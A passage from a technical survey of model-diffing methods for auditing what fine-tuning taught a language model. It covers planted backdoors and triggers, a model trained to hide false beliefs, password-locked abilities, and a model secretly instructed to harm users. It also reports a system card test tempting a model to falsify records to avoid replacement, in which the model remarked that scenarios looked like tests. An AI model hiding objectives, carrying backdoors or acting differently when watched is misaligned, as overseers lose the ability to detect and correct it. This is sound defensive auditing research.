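The appendix to the 2025 paper contains another true before-and-after comparison, although Christian and colleagues did not compute log-ratios for it. They list the twenty most likely first tokens for pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of several Gemma models. For pretrained Gemma 2 2B, these are mostly words that open a sentence, such as "The", "Well" and "Oh", and "Love" is not on the list. After instruction tuning, "Love" is first. In the 27-billion-parameter model, "Love" is first both before and after tuning, while "Pizza" and "Chocolate" drop off the list.

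Instruction tuning may mostly have taught the smaller model to answer in one word when asked to, which would make every one-word answer more probable. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the tuning taught the model to value love. The prompts also differed, because each instruction-tuned model received its usual chat formatting and the pretrained models received plain text.

The mixture-weighted log-ratio would make this mistake more likely. Suppose a pretrained model answers "Love" 4% of the time and "Freedom" 1% of the time, and starts a sentence the rest of the time. After tuning, it answers "Love" 40% of the time and "Freedom" 10%. Both words have a log-ratio of 2.30, so the implicit reward correctly shows no change in the preference between them. The mixture-weighted scores are 0.51 for "Love" and 0.13 for "Freedom", which wrongly suggests that tuning favoured "Love". An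 analyst can use the weighted score to find the answers that changed visibly, but should compare them using the plain log-ratios.

The choice of prompts limits the search more than the size of the vocabulary does. All 54 prompts are variations on two questions, and the search examines only the first token of the answer. Fine-tuning can have much of its effect at a minority of positions later in the answer, which this search would miss. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. The team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions at every position in the trained models' own solutions. The distributions had hardly changed at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in the other.

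On average, the changes were largest near the start of a solution, where a one-word search would look, but large ones also occurred throughout. Few positions changed, but when the team let the base model write solutions and replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices, accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. Whether a position changed depended on the context as well as the word. "The" was one of the most common tokens at positions with large changes, yet most of its occurrences were at positions that barely changed.

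An auditor with both models' weights could combine the two methods by computing the divergence at every position in a varied set of responses, then reading the full vocabulary list at the positions where it is largest. Because the divergence shows where fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most, she would not have to guess the right question in advance.

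## Planted behaviours: finding what fine-tuning taught from logit and activation differences

Comparing two models' logits across the whole vocabulary at many positions in a text produces more numbers than anyone can read, and with a released model nobody knows which changes matter. Researchers therefore plant behaviours so that they have a known answer to check against. They train a topic, a false fact or a bias into a model, then give the versions from before and after fine-tuning to an auditor, usually an AI agent. The auditor has to name what the fine-tuning taught without any hint of what to look for.

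A common example is Cake Bake. Its training documents present bad baking advice, such as using frozen butter and baking at 450 degrees, as established fact. An auditor who mentions the frozen butter has found part of the content, not just the topic of baking. Other models learn to give risky financial advice, to express a love of cats after training only on sequences of numbers, or to hint at a secret word without saying it. Researchers call such models "model organisms".

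Most of this training is supervised, so there is no training reward to recover. Any two models still define an implicit reward, and the tests show whether an auditor could learn what changed by reading it.

### Counting the most raised tokens

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher and colleagues start from ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. By default, they take the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, for every possible next token, they subtract the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's. They keep the 100 tokens with the largest increases, however improbable those tokens are. They then count how often each token made this top 100 and return the tokens with the highest counts.

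The mixture-weighted log-ratio removes junk tokens by discounting those that are improbable under both models. Diff Mining instead looks for tokens that appear in the top 100 at many positions. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a token would appear there by chance at about 0.07% of positions. In a Cake Bake model, "Technique" appeared at 20.1% of positions, "Precision" at 12.2% and "Frozen" at 9.6%.

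Repetition doesn't remove all the junk. For the cat-loving model, "cats" led the list at 11.7%, but the code fragment "$errors" reached 6.8%, the same as one spelling of "cat". For a model whose secret word was "smile", the top twenty included "photographers", "selfies" and "emojis", along with many short words attached to dashes, but not "smile".

A single list also mixes together everything the model learned. To separate topics, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation. They build a matrix $M$ with a row for each position and a column for each token. Each row holds the largest logit increases at that position, with zeros everywhere else. The method then approximates $M$ by a product of two much smaller matrices without negative entries:

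$$M\approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a topic, which gives a weight to every token. Each row of $W$ gives the strength of each topic at one position. Tokens that tend to rise at the same positions end up in the same topic.

The team tried this on a model with two planted subjects, cake baking and comments in Python code, and asked for five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another was mostly about programming. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The last two grouped word endings and words with the same pattern of spacing and capitals. An auditor who did not know there were two subjects would have had to decide which of the five topics mattered.

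### Logit differences and the implicit reward

Kocher and colleagues don't describe their method as reading a reward, but the top-100 version does exactly that. Write $\Delta(v)$ for the increase in token $v$'s logit at one position. The token's log-ratio is then

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}=\Delta(v)-\log\sum_u\pi_{\text{base}}(u)\,e^{\Delta(u)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the last term is the same for every token at that position. In this example with a vocabulary of four tokens, it is 0.61:

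| Token | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Logit difference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 1% | 10.9% | +3.00 | +2.39 |
| oven | 1% | 1.5% | +1.00 | +0.39 |
| the | 60% | 53.7% | +0.50 | −0.11 |
| of | 38% | 34.0% | +0.50 | −0.11 |

Both columns rank the tokens identically, and multiplying by a positive β doesn't change the ranking. Diff Mining therefore counts how often each token has one of the highest token-level implicit rewards. The identical ranking also means that log-probabilities work as well as logits, as *Diff Mining* notes. Some companies that host models return log-probabilities to users, but often for only a few of the most likely tokens, which seriously limits a method that looks for improbable ones. As with token log-ratios generally, a token can rise merely because it leads to something that fine-tuning favoured.

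The constant does affect the factorisation, which uses the sizes of the differences and sets negative values to zero. In the example, all four tokens have positive logit differences, but only "cake" and "oven" have positive log-ratios. If fine-tuning had also added 5 to every logit at this position, the probabilities would be the same, but the entry for "cake" would grow from 3 to 8 and the entry for "the" from 0.5 to 5.5. This position would then have far more influence on the topics.

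The same problem affects a variant that counts how often each token's logit difference is positive. In one Cake Bake model, the difference was positive at 29,862 of 30,000 positions for "cake" and at 20,179 for the less relevant "Applied". Part of the count for "Applied" could come from the arbitrary constant. Using log-ratios would remove this constant from both the variant and the factorisation.

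### Averaging activation differences

A planted behaviour can also show in a model's internal activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of random text. They subtract the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, then average the differences separately for each of the first five tokens. The five resulting vectors show how fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

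Minder and colleagues call their method for interpreting these vectors the Activation Difference Lens. It uses two techniques to turn a vector into words. The simpler one, the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to the vector as if it came from the last layer. The other, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt in which the model has been repeating tokens, and records which token the model predicts next. The method also steers the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations while it writes, using the largest multiple that leaves the text coherent. When they steered the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cosy coffee for cat lovers.

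These vectors are not a recovered reward. Like the learned feedback patterns that Marks and colleagues studied, they may reflect changes that never affect the output. The method also needs access to the model's internals, whereas Diff Mining needs only the logits.

To test whether the results help an auditor, the team gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. A second language model graded the description from 1 to 5. For models trained on false facts, a description that gave only the core topic earned a 2, and higher grades required specific facts. The test used 33 model organisms, made from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

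| What the agent had | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary responses only | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |

The lens helped much more than extra conversation did. Even so, the agent usually learned the topic without learning most of the content.

Minder and colleagues explain the traces as a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can predict the documents slightly better by representing something like "cake" whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the base model's, but only along the difference vector. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse for all three models tested. On unrelated text, predictions improved for the Qwen and Llama models, as overfitting would imply.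 For the Gemma model they got slightly worse, but replacing its activations in other directions had a similar effect.

### When the training data are less uniform

If uniform documents cause the traces, mixing in unrelated documents should weaken them. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even one unrelated sample for every ten false-fact documents greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts of each, none of their agents averaged a grade above 2. Adding web text sometimes weakened the planted behaviour as well, most clearly in a small Llama model, which learned the false facts less strongly.

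*Diff Mining* compares the two methods on Cake Bake versions of Qwen3 1.7B, with training mixtures ranging from no unrelated text to twice as much unrelated text as planted documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining returned a larger share of relevant tokens, and an agent given its list described the fine-tuning better than one given the activation results.

The logit method's advantage may come from counting. A token can be among the 100 most raised at thousands of positions yet remain too improbable to appear in the model's responses, and the count adds up all these small increases. The activation method instead depends on a single average being strong enough to decode.

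However, the comparison covers only one family of model organisms, and it decodes the activation differences with the logit lens, although Minder and colleagues got better results with Patchscope. Diff Mining's settings also came from experiments on a model in the same Cake Bake family, but its results varied little over a wide range of settings, so this probably gave it only a small advantage.

Diluting the training data with more web text also moved pornographic and vulgar words up the token lists in many cases. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier instruction tuning had suppressed these words and that further training on web text brought them back. If so, the log-ratios reflect a real change, but an auditor might spend days looking for a planted behaviour behind it.

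### A model with 52 planted beliefs

A harder test uses a model from an auditing game, in which teams of researchers compete to find what is wrong with it. Its makers trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, then trained it to hide them. Some teams failed to find its hidden objective after tens of hours of work. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to an open copy built on Llama 3.3 70B and found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs.

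| Token | Share of positions in top 100 | Planted belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | The subject of all the beliefs |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in Kotlin code |
| chocolate | 12.5% | They favour recipes with chocolate, even where it is unsuitable |
| atomic | 11.5% | They like an element's atomic number in brackets |
| decimal | 10.8% | They like numbers to have a decimal place |
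| population | 7.7% | They like a country's population in brackets |

The choice of text affected which beliefs showed up. With multilingual text, many of the top tokens were colour words, which matches a belief that reward models prefer Spanish responses containing a colour word. With school mathematics problems, "odds" became prominent, which matches a belief about how to write probabilities.

A token identifies a subject but not the rule the model learned about it. Someone who saw "chocolate" would not know whether the model recommends chocolate, avoids it or was trained on a lot of text about cocoa farming. "Kotlin" is even less informative, because the belief concerns one feature of that programming language. Neither token shows whether the model acts on the belief. Training on documents that describe a belief about chocolate could make "chocolate" more probable without changing the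 recipes the model writes. An auditor who saw the token would know to ask about recipes, but to find the rule she would have to compare the recipes that both models write.

Matching tokens to a known list is also easier than discovering the beliefs. The 52 beliefs mention programming languages, foreign languages, poetry, technology, chemistry, mathematics and much else, so many common words would match at least one. "Tech" counts as a match for a belief about following technological progress, and "math" for one about reassuring users who find mathematics hard. "For" was in the top 100 as often as "population", and an auditor without the list could not be sure which to pursue. A useful control would apply the same matching to tokens from an unrelated pair of models. If those tokens matched a fifth of the beliefs by accident, matching a third would be much less impressive.

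### Sampling with the difference scaled up

An auditor can also use the difference to generate responses and read what comes out. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) introduced this approach, which researchers now usually call logit difference amplification. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability. At each position, the method changes the logits to

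$$z_{\text{amplified}}=z_{\text{ft}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{ft}}-z_{\text{base}})$$

It samples a token, computes both models' logits for the longer text, and repeats. The constant in the logit difference cancels when the softmax turns the result into probabilities:

$$\pi_\alpha(v)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(v)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}\right)^{1+\alpha}$$

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with each token's implicit reward multiplied by $1+\alpha$. Setting α to −1 gives the base model, 0 gives the fine-tuned model, and positive values go further in the direction of fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues used a similar formula to transfer a small model's fine-tuning to a larger model, whereas this method adds the difference back to the same fine-tuned model.

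Scaling the reward token by token has a slightly different effect from scaling the reward for whole responses. In the small language from the earlier discussion of token rewards, fine-tuning raised the probability of "ac" from 25% to 62.5%. Amplification with an α of 1 raises it to 86.5%, while doubling the reward and finding the new best policy would raise it to 89.3%. Amplification gives a lower probability because a token's log-ratio includes the value of what may follow, and the amplified model uses the old value even though doubling the reward changes it.

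Goodfire tested the method on behaviours that were rare in the fine-tuned models:

| Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply about a marriage, after training data with 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| A hateful phrase without the trigger that should produce it | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

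The second result is both a detection and a forecast, because the fully trained model complied in 1 of 100 attempts, but it covers only one prompt. The first test used a language model to classify what was harmful, and the standard may have been loose, since one of the six published examples advises the user to build a friendship with her husband before leaving.

Amplification shows what a behaviour looks like in full sentences, which a list of tokens can't do, but it also amplifies everything else in the difference. Suppose fine-tuning raised a token's probability from one in a million to three in a million. To bring it to 1%, α would have to be above 7 even if no other token gained, and at that strength the text may no longer make sense. Diff Mining could still count the token, because it never samples from the altered distribution.

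Anthropic has used amplification to examine its own models before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, compares it with an earlier snapshot and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The test scenarios tempted the model to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced. Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often than the older versions that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent, and often earlier in the response. It also made the model blunter with users who had their facts wrong, so that it sometimes opened by offering a "reality check".

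Anthropic thinks the first result suggests that the model may represent a scenario as a test even when it is unlikely to say so. The logits directly show only that remarks about being tested had become more probable than in the older model, even where they remained unlikely. The bluntness is easier to interpret. Anthropic attributes it to training against flattery and warns that too much of this training could make a model rude.

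As Goodfire stresses, these rates don't measure how common a behaviour is in normal use. An analyst can estimate that by weighting each sampled response by its probability under the ordinary model divided by its probability under the amplified one, both of which she knows. If amplification made every instance of a behaviour 100 times as likely, each instance would get a weight of 0.01, and a rate of 1 in 50 would become 1 in 5,000. In practice the weights vary between responses, and a few large ones can dominate the estimate.

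*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that these ratios come from the same computations as the samples. It amplifies in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model through the base model and beyond, to bring out failures that fine-tuning suppressed. It also warns against comparing values of α between models, since the same α produces a larger shift when fine-tuning changed the logits more. Goodfire's values, for example, range from 0.3 to 20.

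### How realistic planted behaviours are

Success with a planted behaviour is useful evidence only if ordinary fine-tuning leaves similar traces, and it may not. When Minder and colleagues applied their lens to ordinary chat training, they found few traces or none. Models adapted to a broader field gave intermediate results. In another test, they compared the planted model with the original pretrained model, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent identified the planted subject about as well as before, which suggests that training on one narrow subject left clearer traces than the much more varied chat training.

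Diff Mining has had some success on less artificial models. In a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its R1 model, the tokens that fine-tuning raised most included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". For a model with a mathematics-loving personality, words for mathematics in several languages filled the list. Both results are correct, but anyone who chatted with these models would have noticed this too.

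Later work shows that how researchers plant a behaviour can matter as much as the behaviour itself. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours in two small models: the false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the resulting models showed the behaviour about equally often.

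The most realistic method changed some of the preference data in the original training of OLMo 2, an open model whose full training data are public, and then repeated that stage of training. The other methods added a separate round of training at the end, as most earlier studies had done. The team also trained fresh models from a different family on the finished models' responses.

One of the detection methods was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These are its average success rates:

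| How the model acquired the behaviour | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, within the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Responses of a teacher trained on example chats | 28.9% |
| Responses of a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Responses of a teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The team had matched how often the models displayed the behaviour, so that can't explain the differences. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual model organisms are easy to interpret because specially written training data have an unnatural style. A model that learns from a teacher's ordinary responses isn't trained on that style. Changing only the source of the submarine data also changed how easily the methods found the behaviour, while changing the order of the training examples made little difference.

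Szablewski and colleagues' results on dilution conflict with those of Minder and colleagues. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour clearly harder for the oracle to identify in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour equally frequent with and without the added data, whereas dilution in the earlier experiments sometimes weakened it. The weaker behaviour may explain some of the difficulty in detection that seemed to come from dilution.

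Realistic model organisms are not always harder to interpret. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) checked whether planting a behaviour had also damaged the model. Two of the Cake Bake models from the previous study showed the behaviour equally often, but one had started repeating itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens found more relevant tokens in the model that didn't repeat itself. Across 19 of these models, logit lens success and general knowledge test scores had a correlation of 0.76. Damage to a model can therefore make a detection method look less effective than it is, while an unnatural style can make it look more effective.

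Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in how a Llama model answers medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. The training was narrow, and some versions contained no unrelated data, yet almost none of the words decoded from the activation differences concerned the bias. This may be because the model learned only which answer to choose, not how to write about it, and because a quarter of the examples taught it to answer normally when the patient was outside the group in question.

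This kind of behaviour would probably be difficult for Diff Mining to find too, although neither study tested it. Diff Mining uses text unrelated to the fine-tuning, so it can detect a behaviour only if the behaviour also affects the model's predictions on that text. If fine-tuning changed only a model's answers about Asian patients, every log-ratio on random web text would be zero. Goodfire's test with the hateful phrase had the same limitation, since a perfect backdoor would have no detectable effect without the trigger.

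Accidental behaviours may spread beyond the context they were trained in more than carefully planted ones do. Mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models, for example, spread well beyond the Nerdy personality whose training had encouraged them. Counting the tokens whose logits rose between the models from before and after that training might well have ranked "goblin" near the top. If a behaviour stays within its intended context, the auditor has to supply that context, for example by running Diff Mining on medical cases that mention many kinds of patient instead of on random web pages.

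## Comparison with other ways of explaining fine-tuning

An auditor with a token list from Diff Mining or scores from a recovered reward must still work out what the fine-tuned model learned. She can also have a language model read both models' responses, study the preference data if it is public, look for new features inside the fine-tuned model, or train that model to describe its own changes. Some of these methods need only samples of text, while others need both models' weights or thousands of specially trained models.

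### Reading the responses

A reader can notice some effects of fine-tuning, such as shorter answers, without a reward model. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model can find by reading two models' responses. They gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and a language model listed the differences between each pair of responses. The method then grouped similar differences and used a language model to turn each group into a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables".

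The reading method was compared with one that runs both models' responses through a third model with an SAE and reports the features whose frequency differs most. A judge model checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, recording how often the behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often the hypothesis named the right model. The two methods did about equally well on both measures, but reading gave more useful descriptions. For a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the reading method reported that the model used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe characters and hyphens. Both were right, since the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

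Both methods also found the harmful advice from a Qwen model trained on risky financial tips, although it appeared in only 3.4% of the test pairs. Only reading showed that this model's responses had shortened from about 496 tokens to 68.

Neither method found the behaviour planted in a Gemma model, which was to assume that the user is a woman. They found side effects instead, such as less detailed answers. The model never expressed the assumption in the sampled responses, so reading them could not have revealed it. An auditor with access to both models' probabilities might have found it if she had thought to compare how likely each model was to call the user "madam".

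Recovering a reward takes more work than reading the models' responses, so it should reveal more. No study appears to have tested a recovered reward for whole responses against simply reading them. The closest work is an appendix in which Kempf and colleagues use the KL divergence to find the tokens where two models disagree most. They found real disagreements, but mostly about formatting.

Comparing methods by how accurately they identify the fine-tuned model's responses would favour the reward. If one response in a pair comes from each model, choosing the one with the higher log-ratio is the best possible way to guess which came from the fine-tuned model. A reward would therefore score very well even if it didn't help anyone understand how the models differ. A fairer test would give the same summarising model either random pairs of responses or the pairs whose log-ratios differ most. If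 the second set led to better hypotheses, or revealed a planted behaviour that the first set didn't, the reward would be worth computing.

### Scoring text under two descriptions

An auditor who can sample from a fine-tuned model but can't see its probabilities can still compute a kind of log-ratio. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, scores each response twice with the same pretrained model. The first time, a header above the dialogue describes, for example, an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user. The second time, the header describes an ordinary assistant. The score is

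$$\log P_{\text{pretrained}}(y\mid \text{header A},x)-\log P_{\text{pretrained}}(y\mid \text{header B},x)$$

To test this, Amram gave the chat version of Olmo 3 7B a hidden instruction to secretly want to harm the user but act helpfully, because the situation offered no opportunity for harm. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do about receiving too much change, and Amram removed any answer that revealed the instruction. A single answer is weak evidence. One about a lazy member of a group project scored +0.7 when the harm header was compared with a header describing a secret wish for the user's friendship, which means the answer was about twice as probable under the harm header.

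The models are easier to tell apart when scores are combined over many answers. With 30 answers at a time, the scores distinguished the secretly harmful model from the same model without the instruction with an AUROC of 0.94. When asked to classify the same answers, GPT-4.1 reached only 0.48, and the model that wrote them reached 0.36, which is worse than guessing.

An implicit reward is based on a ratio that compares the fine-tuned and base models on the same prompt, so it reflects whatever fine-tuning changed, including changes nobody suspected. Amram's ratio instead uses a single model to measure how much better one description fits than another, so someone must first propose the descriptions. This ratio also defines a reward, but optimizing it would shift the pretrained model from how it portrays an ordinary assistant to how it portrays a harmful one, and fine-tuning may have taught something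 else.

A harmless model can therefore get a high score. Answers from a model told to love owls also stood out from ordinary answers under the secret-harm header. A header that mentioned only "a hidden intention" separated that model's answers from ordinary ones perfectly, although the owl instruction contained no hidden intention. Given 30 answers and six candidate descriptions, the method picked the right description 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

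Most of these tests used instructions rather than fine-tuning, but Amram also fine-tuned new copies of Olmo on the filtered answers. The scores still separated copies trained on the secretly harmful model's answers from copies trained on ordinary answers, with an AUROC of 0.94. But the copies trained on the harmful model's answers were no more harmful in practice, so it is unclear what an auditor should conclude from the difference in scores.

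If a model's pretrained version is private, another developer's pretrained model may be good enough. Qwen's pretrained model reached 0.82 on Olmo's answers. The fine-tuned model's own probabilities are better evidence if they are available. When Olmo's chat version scored its own answers under the real instructions, it identified all six from ten answers.

### Reading the preference data

When the training data are public, an auditor can look for unwanted lessons before training starts. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, begin with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and write the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept:

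$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i\log c_i(x,y)+\text{a constant for the prompt}$$

Here $c_i$ is a classifier's score for how strongly the response expresses concept $i$, such as refusal or bold text. IR³ also writes a reward as a sum, but fits that sum to an already trained model.

Bhalla and colleagues find the concepts by grouping SAE features into clusters and comparing the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose that 30% of preferred responses and 10% of rejected ones praise the user when the question is about physics, compared with 12% and 10% for all other questions. The preference for praise is then 20 points in physics and 2 points elsewhere. The difference of 18 points suggests that training will teach the model to flatter people who ask about physics. Subtracting the figure for other questions removes differences found across the whole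 dataset, such as those that arise because preferred responses tend to be longer.

They applied this to Dolci, an open dataset used to train the Olmo 3 models, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on it with DPO to test the predictions. Predictions that started from concepts in the responses accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed. Predictions that started from kinds of prompt accounted for 58%, partly because many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures come from Dolci's own prompts and use the same features for the prediction and the outcome, so they don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on other prompts or changes that the features don't capture.

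Separate tests confirmed several specific predictions. Some of Dolci's preferred responses comply with unsafe requests, and all four models the team trained on it refused harmful requests less often after DPO. They also refused harmless requests less often, so DPO may have made them more compliant in general. Llama also became more likely to flatter people who have speculative physics theories, write questionable fan fiction, recognise which benchmark a question came from, and add web links, nearly all of them invented, to answers on sensitive subjects.

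The terms in the reward sum overlap in practice, so subtracting one can also change the others. When the team tried to suppress one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds, such as emoji and tables, usually became rarer too. The best intervention reduced each of the four behaviours specific to certain prompts on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable. Removing the fan fiction examples from the preference data did not stop DPO from increasing the behaviour, possibly because the data for the earlier supervised stage contained a much larger set of similar examples.

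An auditor who read only the preference data could easily have blamed it for everything. The log-ratios between the models before and after DPO would show what that stage changed, and the data could then help explain why. Few auditors will have both the models and the data, since companies often release weights without data.

### Features inside the two models

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. For each piece of text, it computes one set of feature activations $f_j$ and uses them to rebuild both models' activation vectors:

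$$\hat h_{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h_{\text{ft}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{ft}}+b^{\text{ft}}$$

Each feature has a separate direction $d_j$ in each model. If its direction in the base model has length zero, the base model seems not to use the feature, so fine-tuning may have created it.

Early crosscoders found thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the fine-tuned model, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that most were artefacts. They were caused by a training penalty that keeps most features inactive. The penalty for each feature is its activation times the combined length of its two directions, one for each model. If the base model uses a concept only weakly, the penalty can shrink the base model's direction to zero.

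The penalty can also split a shared concept in two. If a feature has an activation of 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model, its penalty is 2. Replacing it with one feature for the base model and another for the fine-tuned model gives the same total penalty, so training does not favor keeping the concept together. Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features discourages the split, because the split version uses two of the allowed features instead of one. With this change, most of the features that seemed new to the fine-tuned model passed a check that they did not also help explain the base model's activations.

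A comparison of the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B found features specific to the chat model. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes. Others respond when the user states something false or asks about the model's own experiences. The feature for questions about the model's experiences was almost four times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?" About 40% of the features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The method can't distinguish new features from old ones that chat training made active in new situations.

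Minder and colleagues tested how much of the change in behaviour the features explain by adding them to the pretrained model's activations in a middle layer and running the result through the rest of the chat model. This reduced the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's by 59%. But adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct reduced it slightly more.

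A simpler method trains an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up on the same pair of models, such an SAE closed 88% of the gap. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, also favours this method after a small test in which the SAE isolated a planted trigger that a crosscoder missed.

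*SAE on activation differences* connects these features with the models' probabilities. It finds positions where the models' predictions differ most, then looks for the feature that accounts for most of the difference. At several positions where one feature mattered, "concerns" was much less likely under the chat model than under the pretrained model. To test the feature, the researchers ran the pretrained model's first 13 layers and the chat model's remaining layers on an offer to help with "any questions". This hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of samples, and in 2% when they added the feature. A log-ratio would have shown that "concerns" had become less likely, but not which internal change was responsible.

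Narrow fine-tuning is harder for crosscoders to capture because a planted behaviour changes the activations so little that a crosscoder can reconstruct them almost perfectly without representing the behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term for errors in reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations, and reserves most of the features for that difference. The paper reports that, in ten models with planted behaviours, steering with one of the top three features could bring out or suppress the behaviour. The results were about as good as those of the Activation Difference Lens, a much simpler method. By default, the crosscoder's training text also included the fine-tuning data where available, though leaving it out reportedly made little difference.

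Two related methods don't need the base model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models from different developers, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, learn a library of features from four other models. They then measure how strongly a new model uses each feature, and train a separate SAE on the part of its activations that the library can't reconstruct. In that SAE, a planted objective was the top-ranked feature in all six runs. An ordinary SAE and a crosscoder both missed it on Mistral, the only model on which they were tried.

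### Training a model to describe its own changes

Features still need labels, whereas Diff Interpretation Tuning trains a fine-tuned model to describe what it has learned. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduce the method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They first fine-tune thousands of copies of one model, each with a different known change. They then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any copy, so that the combined model correctly answers a question about its change. Finally, they add the adapter to copies it was not trained on.

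In the first test, each copy had learned to bring up a secret topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with a certain code. The adapter learned from 4,660 copies and was tested on 100 others, without the code. The second test used copies trained on 100 invented news stories that all expanded on one headline, and the task was to recover the headline. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

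| Adapter trained on | Secret topic, Qwen3-4B | Secret topic, Gemma3-4B | Headline, Qwen3-4B | Headline, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret topics | 4.76 | 4.82 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Headlines | 1.22 | 1.16 | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The adapter identifies secret topics far better than ordinary questioning does. When Goel and colleagues asked each Qwen copy 20 questions and had another language model guess the topic from the answers, the guesses received an average grade of 1.38. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, although it had not encountered such triggers in training.

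But the table also shows that neither adapter was useful for the other task. Each had learned to report one kind of change, and an auditor doesn't know in advance which kind to look for. It would also be worth testing the topic adapter on models with no secret topic, since every model it was trained on had one.

The adapters could not report triggers either. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters to output the first three digits of the code, but they got none of 100 right for any of the five models tested. Guessing would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, so this result is consistent with chance. Goel and colleagues suggest that triggers may be inherently harder to recover than topics, because the model has to be able to produce the topic but only has to recognise the trigger.

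More varied training may help. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a single adapter on models with many kinds of planted behaviour, including 28 that conceal an ability, for example by answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. This approach needs a correct description of every training model, which researchers have when they planted the behaviour themselves. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies the harder case of changes that nobody planted.

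### What helps an investigating agent

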